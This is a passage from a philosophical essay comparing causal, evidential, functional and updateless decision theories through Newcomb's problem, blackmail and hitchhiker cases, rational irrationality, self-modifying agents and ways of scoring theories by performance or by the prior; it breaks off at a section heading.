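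Kumar and Kokotajlo's project (b) depends less on there being normative facts. Once an engineer has decided what she wants from her machine, which situations it will face and how she will score the results, it is a matter of fact which procedure scores highest, and an anti-realist can investigate that as well as anyone. But he cannot tell a causal decision theorist that two-boxing is irrational, unless he means only that two-boxers score low.

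## Rational acts and the best dispositions to have

One argument would join the two projects. If it works, finding out which procedures serve agents best also settles which acts are rational, and a causal decision theorist who admits that one-boxers get rich must admit that one-boxing is rational. The argument concerns dispositions, which are standing tendencies to choose in a certain way in a certain kind of situation:

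1. A certain disposition, such as the disposition to one-box or to refuse blackmailers, is the best one to have.
2. It is rational to acquire the best disposition.
3. Acts that express a rationally acquired disposition are rational.
4. So one-boxing, or refusing the blackmailer, is rational.

Most philosophers reject premise 3. They think a good reason to be a certain sort of person may not be a reason to do what that sort of person does. According to Schwarz, it is standard lore in decision theory that being irrational is sometimes better for the agent.

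### Rewards for irrationality

In 1978 Gibbard and Harper concluded from Newcomb's problem that if someone predicts behavior very well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will be richly rewarded. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis quoted them with approval, though he preferred to say "pre-rewarded", because the money is already in the box and the choice does not cause it to be there.

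Lewis then asked whether one-boxers must accept the moral too, and found to his regret that they need not. Suppose the predictor changes sides and leaves the million only for people she expects to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT. With these prizes, EDT favors one-boxing if it makes the million more likely by more than 0.001, and two-boxing if the difference is smaller. That leaves three possibilities:

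- If one-boxing is irrational by EDT, the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. One-boxing then makes the million almost certain, so EDT favors it.
- If two-boxing is irrational by EDT, she fills the box for two-boxers, so EDT favors two-boxing.
- If EDT is indifferent, neither choice is irrational and she never fills the box. The million is then equally unlikely either way, so EDT favors taking the extra $1,000 and is not indifferent.

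Nobody could set up a problem in which followers of EDT foresee, at the moment of choice, that the choice they consider irrational is the one that pays, because each possibility contradicts itself. They can therefore go on treating the one-boxers' millions as evidence while two-boxers go on dismissing them, which Lewis called a standoff.

Followers of EDT lose this protection in the transparent version of the problem. They take both boxes whatever they see, the predictor expects this, and so they usually see an empty box. Lewis's proof still holds, because they know whether the million is there by the time they choose. But they have to explain why people who would leave the visible $1,000 end up so much richer. The natural explanation is the one two-boxers give in the original problem, that the predictor favors irrational people. Both academic camps therefore have reason to say that irrationality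 can be rewarded.

### Parfit and Gauthier

Parfit argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that leads to irrational acts, which he called "rational irrationality". In a 1984 example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer influence him. Taking the drug is rational, but his raving afterwards is irrational, even though the plan depends on it.

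David Gauthier accepted premise 3. He wanted to show that people who care only about their own ends have reason to keep their agreements. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes the definition from Gauthier's 1986 book, on which a disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as those he would make with any other disposition. Gauthier held that the choices that express such a disposition are also rational.

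Gauthier also assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell how they will act. In a version of the twin prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, a stranger replaces the twin. She judges people's dispositions correctly 99 percent of the time and cooperates only with those she takes for cooperators. A cooperator can then expect $990,000 and a defector $11,000, the same as one-boxers and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT can accept these figures as a reason to become a cooperator, since the disposition causes the stranger to cooperate. He disagrees with Gauthier only about what to do once the stranger has made her judgment, because defecting then gains him $1,000 and costs him nothing.

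In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replied with a case in which the best disposition leads to disaster. Two people are on a desert island, and each can see how the other is disposed to act. One makes himself a "threat-fulfiller" and regularly threatens to explode a bomb, aiming to make the other his slave. The other can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer", so he does. Then the first man forgets this for a moment and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer knows the bomb will go off if he refuses. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer, but that it is not rational to ignore this threat.

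He also considers a man who acquires the disposition by making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The man has an excellent reason to hold this belief, but the reason has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. He is in the same position as someone paid by a rich eccentric to believe that the earth is flat.

Premise 3 has an attraction that the coconut example doesn't address. The father in Parfit's robbery becomes irrational by taking a drug. Without a drug he would have to do it by deciding to, and a person who rejects premise 3 may find that impossible. The philosopher Gregory Kavka illustrated this in 1983 with a billionaire who offers $1,000,000 to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next afternoon. He pays in the morning, whether or not they go on to drink it. People who know that they will have no reason to drink the toxin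 when the afternoon comes can hardly intend to drink it. If acts were rational whenever they came from rational dispositions or intentions, drinking would be rational and the difficulty would go away. But this shows only that premise 3 would be convenient to believe, which is Parfit's point about the threat-ignorer.

The philosopher Richard Chappell brought Parfit's argument to LessWrong in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, where he equated Gauthier's position with Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky had described a two-boxer, Rachel, who envies only the choice made by Irene, a one-boxer. Chappell denied that Rachel envies the choice. In his view, she would like to have had Irene's disposition while the predictor was examining her, and then to take both boxes. He also imagined a demon that tortures anyone whose brain scan shows more than a minimal capacity for reason. It would then be good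 to be irrational, he argued, but that would not make any irrational act reasonable.

One commenter answered that theories such as UDT are meant for situations in which the world responds to what an agent would do, not to why she would do it. This answers the demon case but not Parfit's, in which the bomber does respond to what his victim would do and makes the threat only by mistake.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, accepts such disasters as a consequence of following a good policy. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he discusses a similar case and compares the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet at excellent odds. The comparison is fair if one should judge the act by the odds that held before the threat, but Parfit would deny that. Unlike the gambler, who has already placed his bet, the threat-ignorer can still hand over the coconut.

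Gauthier himself later gave up part of premise 3. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he holds that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent at least as well off as she would have been without the plan. According to the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory supported both assurances of cooperation and threats of retaliation, while his 1994 theory supports only the assurances.

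The revision in Gauthier's mature theory handles the coconut case, since a man who had never become a threat-ignorer would have handed the coconut over and lived. But in the cases where FDT departs from both CDT and EDT, the theory supports only half of what the AI-safety decision theorists want. The hitchhiker should pay, because he would have died in the desert if he had not been willing to. Someone who sees the million in the transparent box should leave the $1,000, for a similar reason. But a victim who has resolved to refuse blackmail and receives a demand anyway should give in, because refusing costs her $1,000,000, and she would have lost only $1,000 if she had never made the resolution.

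Stephen Darwall, who also wrote about the debate between Parfit and Gauthier, thinks that theories of rational conduct often differ systematically over how rational action, rational agency and the good are related. He complains that philosophers have studied these differences far less than the corresponding differences in ethics.

### Theories that put success first

Other academics have tried to tie rationality more closely to doing well. Edward McClennen defended "resolute choice" in 1990. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out, even when she would choose differently if she considered only what lay ahead. An agent who reconsiders at every step cannot use plans that require her to give something up later. McClennen wanted rationality to be "a positive capacity, not a liability".

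In Christopher Meacham's 2010 "cohesive" decision theory, agents act as they would have bound themselves to act. Meacham suggested that if one theory's followers generally end up richer than another's, this is at least an initial reason to prefer the first theory. His theory closely resembles the version of UDT in which the agent chooses a policy, which Wei Dai reached the same year.

Greene groups these theories with Gauthier's as "success-first" decision theories, and Bensinger places MIRI's work in the same tradition. Greene wants decision theorists to work like pharmaceutical scientists, who look for treatments and test their effects. Greene's model is an experiment by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory ranks the two answers equally and recommends picking at random, which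 wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever its rationale.

In Newcomb's problem, the approach requires an independent variable, which is what the experimenter changes. If she varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxers always come out $1,000 ahead. If she varies the theory that the agents follow and lets the predictor respond to it, followers of a one-boxing theory tend to get $1,000,000 and followers of a two-boxing theory $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that one can favor one-boxing on causal grounds without accepting EDT, in both the original and transparent versions of the problem.

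One large obstacle, according to Greene, is that most decision theorists think what it is rational to do depends on the agent's beliefs, while an experiment seems to test only her actual situation. Greene proposes writing down the agent's beliefs in full, imagining a situation in which they are accurate, and working out who would succeed there.

This explains why intelligent people on each side find the other side baffling, but it doesn't show that the test of theories is also the right test for acts. A causal decision theorist can accept both results and reply that she is not choosing a theory when she stands in front of the boxes.

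Premise 1 is not secure either. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the demon has tried to detect what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put in the million only if the agent would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so if the demon is right, committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think either problem is more far-fetched than the other, and concludes that nobody can say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world.

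One of his readers replied that vengeful demons are rare, while situations like Newcomb's problem are common because people offer trust and power to those they judge trustworthy. That is probably true, and it defends premise 1 for the actual world, but it makes the premise an empirical claim about which predictors people meet.

### A theory that would replace itself

Demski and Bensinger ask which decision theory an agent would choose to follow, rather than relying on Gauthier's definition. A theory has self-endorsement, or reflective consistency, if its followers would choose it again. Demski argues that followers of CDT and EDT would often pick FDT over their own theory if they could choose a procedure for later problems, while followers of FDT would keep theirs. In his view, the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should take the best actions. MacAskill distinguishes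 these levels carefully, but this only makes it clearer that they conflict under CDT.

However, a machine that runs CDT would not turn itself into a follower of FDT. It would probably become what AI-safety researchers call "son of CDT". Suppose the machine rewrites itself at 7 a.m., expecting to play the twin prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. An engineer will make one copy at eight. This copy will inherit the changes, so by becoming a cooperator the machine causes both to cooperate, and each receives $1,000,000. The engineer made another copy at six. The rewrite cannot affect that copy, so CDT favors a successor that defects against it. The older copy reasons in the same way, and each receives $1,000.

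The successor therefore responds to correlations that result from its own rewriting and ignores earlier ones. A comment on Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) applies this to Newcomb's problem. Two people who follow CDT and now commit to one-boxing would one-box only if the predictor based his prediction on what they were like after committing.

Others can exploit this gap. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has obtained a machine's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the machine pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the machine will pay. The machine can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. But the researcher uses the original code to predict what the machine will become, and rewriting cannot change that code. A machine that starts with CDT therefore sees no benefit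 in becoming one that refuses, so it pays.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in his 2018 discussion with Michael Cohen, using a game in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other player refuses. An agent who follows a theory like FDT can predictably refuse any offer below $9.99, so an agent who follows CDT will offer $9.99. Yudkowsky expected the successors of CDT to give in as well. Cohen doubted that the other player could say which agents count as successors, and another participant pointed out that a successor might hide its history.

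Bensinger objects to CDT as a theory of rationality because it does not endorse itself, needs the ability to modify itself to do well by its own standard, and recommends a patchwork of two rules when a simpler theory is available. He thinks that anyone who accepts son of CDT has already given up what made CDT attractive and might as well adopt UDT.

A defender of CDT can reply, as in the case of the engineer who builds a one-boxing machine, that replacing oneself may be rational even if the replacement's acts are not. Garfinkel adds that few philosophers think utilitarianism is refuted by the fact that it may advise people not to reason as utilitarians. The line at seven o'clock is also not arbitrary to a defender of CDT, because rewriting the machine affects copies made later but not those made earlier, and CDT holds that such differences matter.

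Garfinkel also questioned whether the patchwork would be as odd as Bensinger claimed. Bensinger had imagined a woman who changes her decision rule at 20 and then coordinates her vote with friends because their thinking converged with hers the following summer, but not because they grew up together. Garfinkel replied that changing herself would not cause other people to vote differently, so CDT would give her no reason to consider either correlation. He seems to be right, unless her new way of thinking spreads to her friends as the machine's does to its later copy.

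Another difficulty for the argument is that son of CDT also has self-endorsement. Yudkowsky describes it as reflectively consistent, and says that decision theories have more than one such stable end point. CDT's lack of self-endorsement may count against it, but self-endorsement cannot show that FDT is better than son of CDT. To show that, Bensinger needs his claim about simplicity, and Garfinkel did not see why the elegance of the procedure that a criterion recommends should bear on whether the criterion is correct.

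### Keeping the benefits without premise 3

If premise 3 is false, an agent may still want the benefits of being a cooperator or of being hard to blackmail, and it can get them in several ways.

MacAskill proposes to evaluate everything by the same standard. On his global version of CDT, the right act, disposition, character or set of rules is the one with the highest causal expected utility. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore be the right act even when the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because the dilemma will recur or because other people can tell who is a cooperator. He credits the community around LessWrong with paying more attention than academics do to what sort of agent to become. He dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" because no single thing is both rational and irrational when a rational disposition leads to an irrational act.

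Demski found it odd that someone could accept this and still see no clear sense in which FDT does best. If a theory may evaluate anything, it may evaluate an algorithm's output on a given input, and he thinks global CDT then agrees with FDT about which output is best. MacAskill can allow this as one more verdict, but he would still deny that it makes the act rational.

Schwarz would change what the agent wants. He imagines a prisoner, Twinky, and her clone. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish Twinky who follows CDT confesses. Now suppose she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own, so that she wants the smallest total:

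| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

If Schwarz wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. When such an agent faces a prisoner's dilemma with its clone, silence is better if the clone is silent and no worse if the clone confesses, so CDT favors silence. Similarly, a proud man who would rather ruin both himself and his blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

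This makes both the disposition and the act rational, which global CDT does not. The drawback is that the agent really has the new desires. The proud man no longer wants only money and safety, and he will also act on his pride where it does him no good. Schwarz might answer that most people are like this already. He told the reader who defended one-boxing as a form of trustworthiness that real people care about integrity, reputation and punishing unfair offers, and wondered how much of the case for FDT depends on leaving such things out.

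Changing what the agent believes can have a similar effect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that an agent in Newcomb's problem may be a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the box. One-boxing causes the real agent to find $1,000,000 if she is a simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she isn't. Provided she cares about the real agent's winnings, CDT favors one-boxing once the probability that she is a simulation exceeds about 0.1 percent. They investigate how far such beliefs can make CDT agree with the best advance policy in other problems. The approach depends on the agent having good reason to hold these beliefs, and she has no such reason if the predictor works from a questionnaire.

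In July 2026, Schmied proposed renaming the AI-safety project "commitment theory". His proposal leaves the agent's desires and beliefs unchanged. He asks readers to make a "great commitment" now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to doing. A hitchhiker who has made this commitment pays the driver because he would have promised to in advance, even if he had never thought about deserts before. Schmied compares this to telling oneself in the evening to get up early, which can be enough to get a person out of bed. He thinks the commitment leads to the same acts as FDT without any claim that those acts are rational. He regards Meacham's theory as FDT's closest academic relative, but sees it as a drawback that, on this theory, those acts are rational.

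Because the commitment begins at a particular time, it might seem to have the same gap as son of CDT. Schmied replies that hardly anyone has been predicting people closely enough for the difference between the two to matter. A harder question is whether the hitchhiker still has a choice once he reaches the city. Schwarz distinguishes deciding from "binding", which turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. He is willing to suppose that ideally rational agents can bind themselves, and says that they might then one-box without deciding to. If the great commitment is binding, the hitchhiker makes no choice at the cash machine and premise 3 is unnecessary. If he can still leave without paying, he needs a reason to pay. Schmied offers loyalty to one's past self, which resembles the integrity that Schwarz would count among the agent's desires.

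Schmied has two objections to global CDT. The first is that it splits a single insight, to act as one would have committed oneself to act, into separate judgments about rules, dispositions and characters. The second concerns a version of counterfactual mugging in which the parity of a remote digit of π replaces the coin toss, and the predictor asks for the $100 if the digit is odd. An agent who has never considered such cases learns that the digit is odd. Global CDT evaluates her possible dispositions by what she knows now, and she knows that the $10,000 was never available, so it favors a disposition to refuse. If she had made the great commitment, she would ask what it would have been good to commit to before she knew the digit, and she would pay.

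The determinism matters less than Schmied suggests. Under global CDT, the agent should also keep her $100 after an ordinary toss if she first thought about her dispositions only once she knew the result. And if she had considered the problem before she learned the digit and before the predictor examined her, the best disposition by global CDT's standard would have been one to pay. Schmied has found a real difference between the two views, but MacAskill need not regard it as a failure of his view, because by the time the agent considers the problem, no disposition she could acquire would gain her anything for her $100.

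## What it means for one decision theory to outperform another

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that it performs better than its rivals. They say that its followers "achieve more utility" than followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem, than followers of EDT in the smoking lesion, and than both in Parfit's hitchhiker. Critics deny that this shows FDT to be correct. Some also deny that FDT performs better, because there is more than one way to add up what an agent gets.

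Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret whose exposure would cost the victim $50,000. He tries to predict who will pay. His threats reach 99 percent of the people who would pay ("payers") and 1 percent of those who would refuse ("refusers"). Averaged over everyone, threatened or not, the losses are:

Payers: 0.99 × $1,000 = $990

Refusers: 0.01 × $50,000 = $500

Out of 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, 990 payers and 10 refusers receive a threat. Each threatened payer loses $1,000 and each threatened refuser loses $50,000, so the payers lose $990,000 in total and the refusers lose $500,000. Refusers therefore do better overall, but payers do better among people who have been threatened, since each of the ten threatened refusers would have saved $49,000 by paying.

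Followers of CDT and EDT pay this blackmailer, and followers of FDT refuse. But if exposure would cost more than $99,000, refusers lose more than $990 on average, so paying is better on both counts and followers of FDT pay too. They would also pay if the blackmailer lowered his demand to $500 and predicted just as well, since paying would then cost $495 on average. James, a reader of Schwarz's post, objected that Schwarz had overlooked this willingness to pay small demands. Schwarz answered that if the blackmailer is reliable enough, a follower of FDT will still accept ruin to save a dollar.

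### Four ways to keep score

The passages that MacAskill collected in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* measure success sometimes over a lifetime and sometimes over repeats of one dilemma. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's draft, proposed a measure that the FDT paper does not state, which is expected utility by the prior, meaning the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. The measures give different results for the blackmail victims:

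| Measure | Payers lose | Refusers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime average, if nothing else in life depends on the policy | $990 | $500 |
| Average over repeats that start before the prediction | $990 | $500 |
| Average over repeats that start with the threat | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Result for a person who has received the threat | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss by the prior | $990 | $500 |

The result of comparing decision theories on a repeated problem depends on where the tester chooses to begin each round. Agents who refuse to pay the blackmailer do better if each round begins before he makes his prediction, but agents who pay do better if it begins when the letter arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares speak of agents who "face the dilemma repeatedly", which fits either reading.

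A lifetime has an obvious starting point, but an agent's lifetime score depends on everything else the agent encounters. If a reputation for stubbornness costs a refuser $600 over the years, her average loss rises to $1,100, and she would have done better as a payer. Schwarz grants that it makes sense to ask which rule an engineer should give an agent to maximize its lifetime utility, but points out that the answer could still be CDT, for example if somebody offers followers of FDT only bad options. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has FDT compete directly against other theories in a simulation, and argues that it also performs well on classical problems of game theory. Such a simulation can show which theory does best in the environment the programmer wrote, but not whether that environment resembles the real one.

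The comparison also depends on whether one agent switches theories or all of the theory's followers do. Schwarz imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would probably never have been born, so if he follows FDT, he has children. Schwarz concludes that followers of FDT have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT. One reader objected that a son who follows FDT and a son who follows CDT face different choices, because for the follower of FDT the alternative to misery is not existing. The objection works if father and son always follow the same theory. But if only the son switches to CDT, his father still has him, and the son can stay childless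 and be happier.

Even under the lifetime measure, people can disagree about whether to count only what following a theory causes or also what it is a sign of. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be "great news" to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that if his daughter might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT. A commenter found this baffling, since she has the gene or lacks it whatever theory she follows. Bentham's Bulldog similarly claims that in the smoking lesion problem, followers of EDT smoke less and so have better health on average. This is true only if the lesion influences who follows EDT. If people with and without the lesion are equally likely to follow EDT, and all of EDT's followers refrain from smoking, those followers get cancer as often as everyone else and miss the pleasure of smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares note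 that in a population of such people nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion.

Schwarz prefers to measure results in the situation the agent is in. By that measure, CDT wins in the blackmail case and in the transparent Newcomb problem, whether the agent sees a full box or an empty one. He accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better than selfish followers of CDT on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is to compare the theories' results in many different problems, ignoring how the agent got into each one, though he adds that he cannot prove this to someone who disagrees. His test leaves out the refusers' only advantage, which is that they rarely receive threats.

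### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory does best in every problem. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, or to everyone who always picks the alphabetically first option. They therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in that dilemma.

The condition about beliefs is there because an agent can lose through a mistake that has nothing to do with her decision theory. A refuser who thinks the blackmailer threatens 1 percent of refusers, when he threatens 3 percent, will lose $1,500 on average and would have done better to pay. The words "in the dilemma at hand" exclude cases such as Newcomb's Revenge, in which the demon rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. "Behavior" has to include what the agent would do as well as what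 she does, since most refusers never receive a threat and are safe only because of how they would respond to one. The draft that Schwarz refereed made this explicit with the phrase "actual and counterfactual behavior".

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that Newcomb's problem is unfair because it ties the agent's winnings to her judgment about a decision problem, just as a law against FDT would tie her welfare to her theory. A commenter on LessWrong replied that for any theory, one can imagine a world that punishes its followers, and that this is why people call such problems unfair. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, however, Newcomb's predictor does not care how or why someone takes one box, as long as the person does so predictably. Similarly, the blackmailer avoids people who would refuse, whether they follow FDT or are merely proud.

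That difference is real but hard to define. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their imaginary follower of FDT, and punishes every player who makes the same choice as the copy. Fiona always loses, while followers of CDT and EDT may win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to her and would rather compare her score with that of a CDT follower who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They do not know a general way to convert unfair problems into matching ones. The difficulty is worse than they suggest, because the game seems to meet their own definition of a fair problem. The copy's choice is fixed, every player faces the same rule, and the payoff depends only on what the player does.

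In his referee report, Schwarz raises a more basic problem about what "depends" means. If it means that the agent's behavior is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often beat FDT. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which followers of FDT do better over the long run in many, though not all, fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT. MacAskill similarly argues that declaring FDT the winner in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion begs the question, because defenders of CDT say that two-boxing brings more expected utility in the first, and defenders of EDT say the same of not smoking in the second.

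In the blackmail case, a causal decision theorist and a follower of FDT each use their own theory to decide what to compare. The causal decision theorist holds fixed whether the threat has arrived. If it has, the payer does $49,000 better than the refuser, and if it has not, neither loses anything, so being a payer is sometimes better and never worse. The follower of FDT lets the chance of a threat vary with the policy, and calculates an expected loss of $990 for payers and $500 for refusers.

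Yudkowsky and Soares use the same kind of argument themselves. Two-boxers say that their choice is dominant. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every way of imagining alternatives comes with its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot be a neutral test between theories. They prefer to judge each theory by the utility it tends to achieve in practice. Their critics have extended the argument to that test too. It is less damaging there because anyone can count the money. In the blackmail case, nobody disputes the figures, but people disagree about which ones bear on what the victim should do.

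### Scoring policies by the prior

Demski agreed with MacAskill that the FDT paper had "dropped the ball" by not describing a simple setting in which fairness has an exact definition. He thinks such a setting exists, and that UDT shows more clearly than FDT what the AI-safety decision theorists are trying to achieve. A theory is prior-optimal if it picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities that held before the agent observed anything. Prior-optimality is precisely defined for a single-player game written as a decision tree.

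Demski relies on cousin_it's post *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), which takes its definition of such games from standard game theory. A game is a tree of branching points. Chance picks the branch at some points, with stated probabilities, and the player picks at the others. Each path ends in a number, the player's utility. Any points the player can't tell apart form an "information set". A strategy specifies what the player does at each information set, either with certainty or at random, and the solution is the strategy with the highest expected utility.

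A problem with a predictor needs an extra step. To write counterfactual mugging as a tree, cousin_it includes a point at which the predictor simulates the player and the simulated player chooses. The same device works for blackmail:

1. The blackmailer simulates the victim reading his letter, and the simulated victim pays or refuses.
2. Chance decides whether he sends the real letter. The probability is 99 percent if the simulated victim paid and 1 percent if she refused.
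3. If he sends it, the real victim pays or refuses.

The player cannot tell step 1 from step 3, so the two steps belong to one information set and her strategy must give the same instruction for both. Paying has an expected loss of $990, and refusing has an expected loss of $500. If she tosses a coin each time, her expected loss is $12,750, because the letter comes half the time and she then refuses in half of those cases. The prior-optimal strategy is to refuse.

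Demski says that this setting needs no definition of fairness, because it cannot represent an unfair problem. A tree can show what the player does and what she gets for it, but not which theory she follows.

Demski describes UDT as what remains after dropping a requirement that game theorists usually impose, and CDT's advice as what follows from keeping it. The requirement, which he calls "subgame-optimality", is that every later choice in a strategy must be best from the point where the player makes it. At step 3 of the blackmail tree, the real victim loses $1,000 by paying or $50,000 by refusing, so the best choice from there is to pay, but the best strategy for the whole tree is to refuse. This conflict doesn't arise in an ordinary tree, where each decision comes up once and the player remembers her earlier moves. If a strategy for an ordinary tree made a poor choice at some point it might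 reach, the player could improve the strategy by changing that choice alone. In the blackmail tree, changing the choice at step 3 also changes it at step 1.

Academic philosophers have long argued about whether to keep this requirement. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that a rational agent can resolutely stick to a plan, as McClennen held. Some of these arguments are based on the value of not reconsidering. Others are based on evaluating procedures for deliberating, with the conclusion that it is rational to act on a beneficial one.

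The tree's exact answer depends on how the tree is drawn, and a causal decision theorist would draw it differently. In her tree, chance first determines whether the letter comes, with some probability q, and the victim then chooses whether to pay. Paying has an expected loss of q × $1,000 and refusing has one of q × $50,000, so paying is better whenever q is above zero. This tree also has a prior, and followers of CDT are prior-optimal in it. The two trees differ in whether the blackmailer's prediction counts as one of the victim's own choices, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. A commenter on cousin_it's post noticed the general problem that anyone can find the best strategy for a given diagram, but explaining why the diagram should look like that requires a further theory.

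Cousin_it also notes that the model cannot represent logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about matters that logic or mathematics already settles, such as the output of a program nobody has run. Demski adds that the model does not cover games between several players. He says Yudkowsky and Soares had reason to leave this measure out of their paper, because they wanted to focus on the hardest problems, where logical uncertainty makes it unclear what the prior is.

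### The sandwich and the letter

MacAskill found it striking that the FDT paper never mentions prior-optimality, and he offered a simple counterexample to it. Someone has to choose between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. She used to think she preferred avocado, but she has now tasted both and prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by her prior, yet she should obviously take the hummus.

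Demski answered that the prior ranks policies, and a policy can respond to what the agent learns. Suppose that she originally gave avocado a 70 percent chance of being her favorite, and that her favorite is worth $10 to her and the other sandwich $4. The expected values, by that prior, are:

Always take avocado: 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × $4 = $8.20

Always take hummus: 0.3 × $10 + 0.7 × $4 = $5.80

Taste both and take the favorite: $10

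Under the policy that is best by the prior, someone who discovers that she likes hummus therefore takes hummus, so the example doesn't count against prior-optimality. Prior-optimality departs from ordinary reasoning when the situation people face depends on how they would respond to it. The choice of sandwiches doesn't depend on what she would choose after tasting them, so she loses nothing by acting on what she has learned. But the blackmailer sends his letters according to how people would respond, so a policy of paying when a letter comes brings more letters.

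MacAskill had also said that the prior did not seem a compelling standard for judging decision theories, and Demski's answer to the sandwich example does not address that objection. The objection is stronger when one asks which prior to use. Once the victim is reading the letter, the probability that she has received it is 1. Demski's principle is that anyone who states a decision problem must also specify how agents come to be in it. He calls this the problem's "construction", and it supplies the probabilities. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI, said that followers of FDT should expect to do well from the "natural" starting point, but not from every starting point.

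This makes the history of a problem part of the problem. A second blackmailer might make the same demand and threat but predict nothing, and write to 2 percent of the population at random. People who would pay lose $20 on average and people who would refuse lose $1,000, so a follower of FDT pays him. But she refuses to pay the predictor, even if the two letters are identical and ignoring either would cost her $50,000. Demski accepts that a follower of CDT or EDT, considering only her current choice, would regard these as the same decision problem. Schwarz thinks that is correct, because he thinks how a situation arose is generally irrelevant to what it is right to do in it.

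James, the reader who raised the point about small demands, tried to settle the matter by treating thought experiments as unit tests, the automatic checks programmers run on small pieces of code. The theory is written as a program that takes in a problem and returns a strategy, and the problem as a program that takes in a strategy and returns a score. James maintained that FDT passes every test and its rivals do not. Schwarz replied that someone must still decide what counts as passing, and that by his standards FDT fails all the cases in James's post. James's format implicitly makes that decision by scoring whole strategies. Such a program can credit refusers for the threats they never receive, while one that takes in the letter and the victim's response to it would score paying higher.

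Two AI-safety researchers, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), share some philosophers' doubts about performance as a test. In *Winning isn't enough*, they argue that "winning" gives very little guidance about which norms of rationality to follow. Under some definitions of winning, a very wide range of beliefs and decisions count as rational, while other definitions rely on substantial assumptions that need their own defense. They conclude that people must also appeal to principles that do not rest on performance.

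The scores are enough to settle some decisions. If the blackmailer will inspect an engineer's machine before choosing his victims, the engineer should build a refuser. A causal decision theorist can agree, because building a refuser causes the average loss to fall from $990 to $500. But a victim who already holds the letter may know all these figures and still not know what to do. She needs a reason either to count the threats that her policy would usually have prevented or to leave them out, and none of the measures provides one.

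## How each side uses intuitions about cases

A victim who already holds the blackmailer's letter may find it obvious whether to pay. Philosophers call such a judgment an intuition. AI-safety decision theorists and academic philosophers both rely on intuitions, but they use them differently. Some people treat an intuition as evidence, so if a theory recommends an act that seems plainly wrong, they conclude that the theory is false. Others weigh the intuition against general principles and give up whichever they find less believable. A designer can also treat it as a specification, a result that the finished theory has to deliver, and keep working on a theory that doesn't deliver it yet.

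### Evidence, principles and specifications

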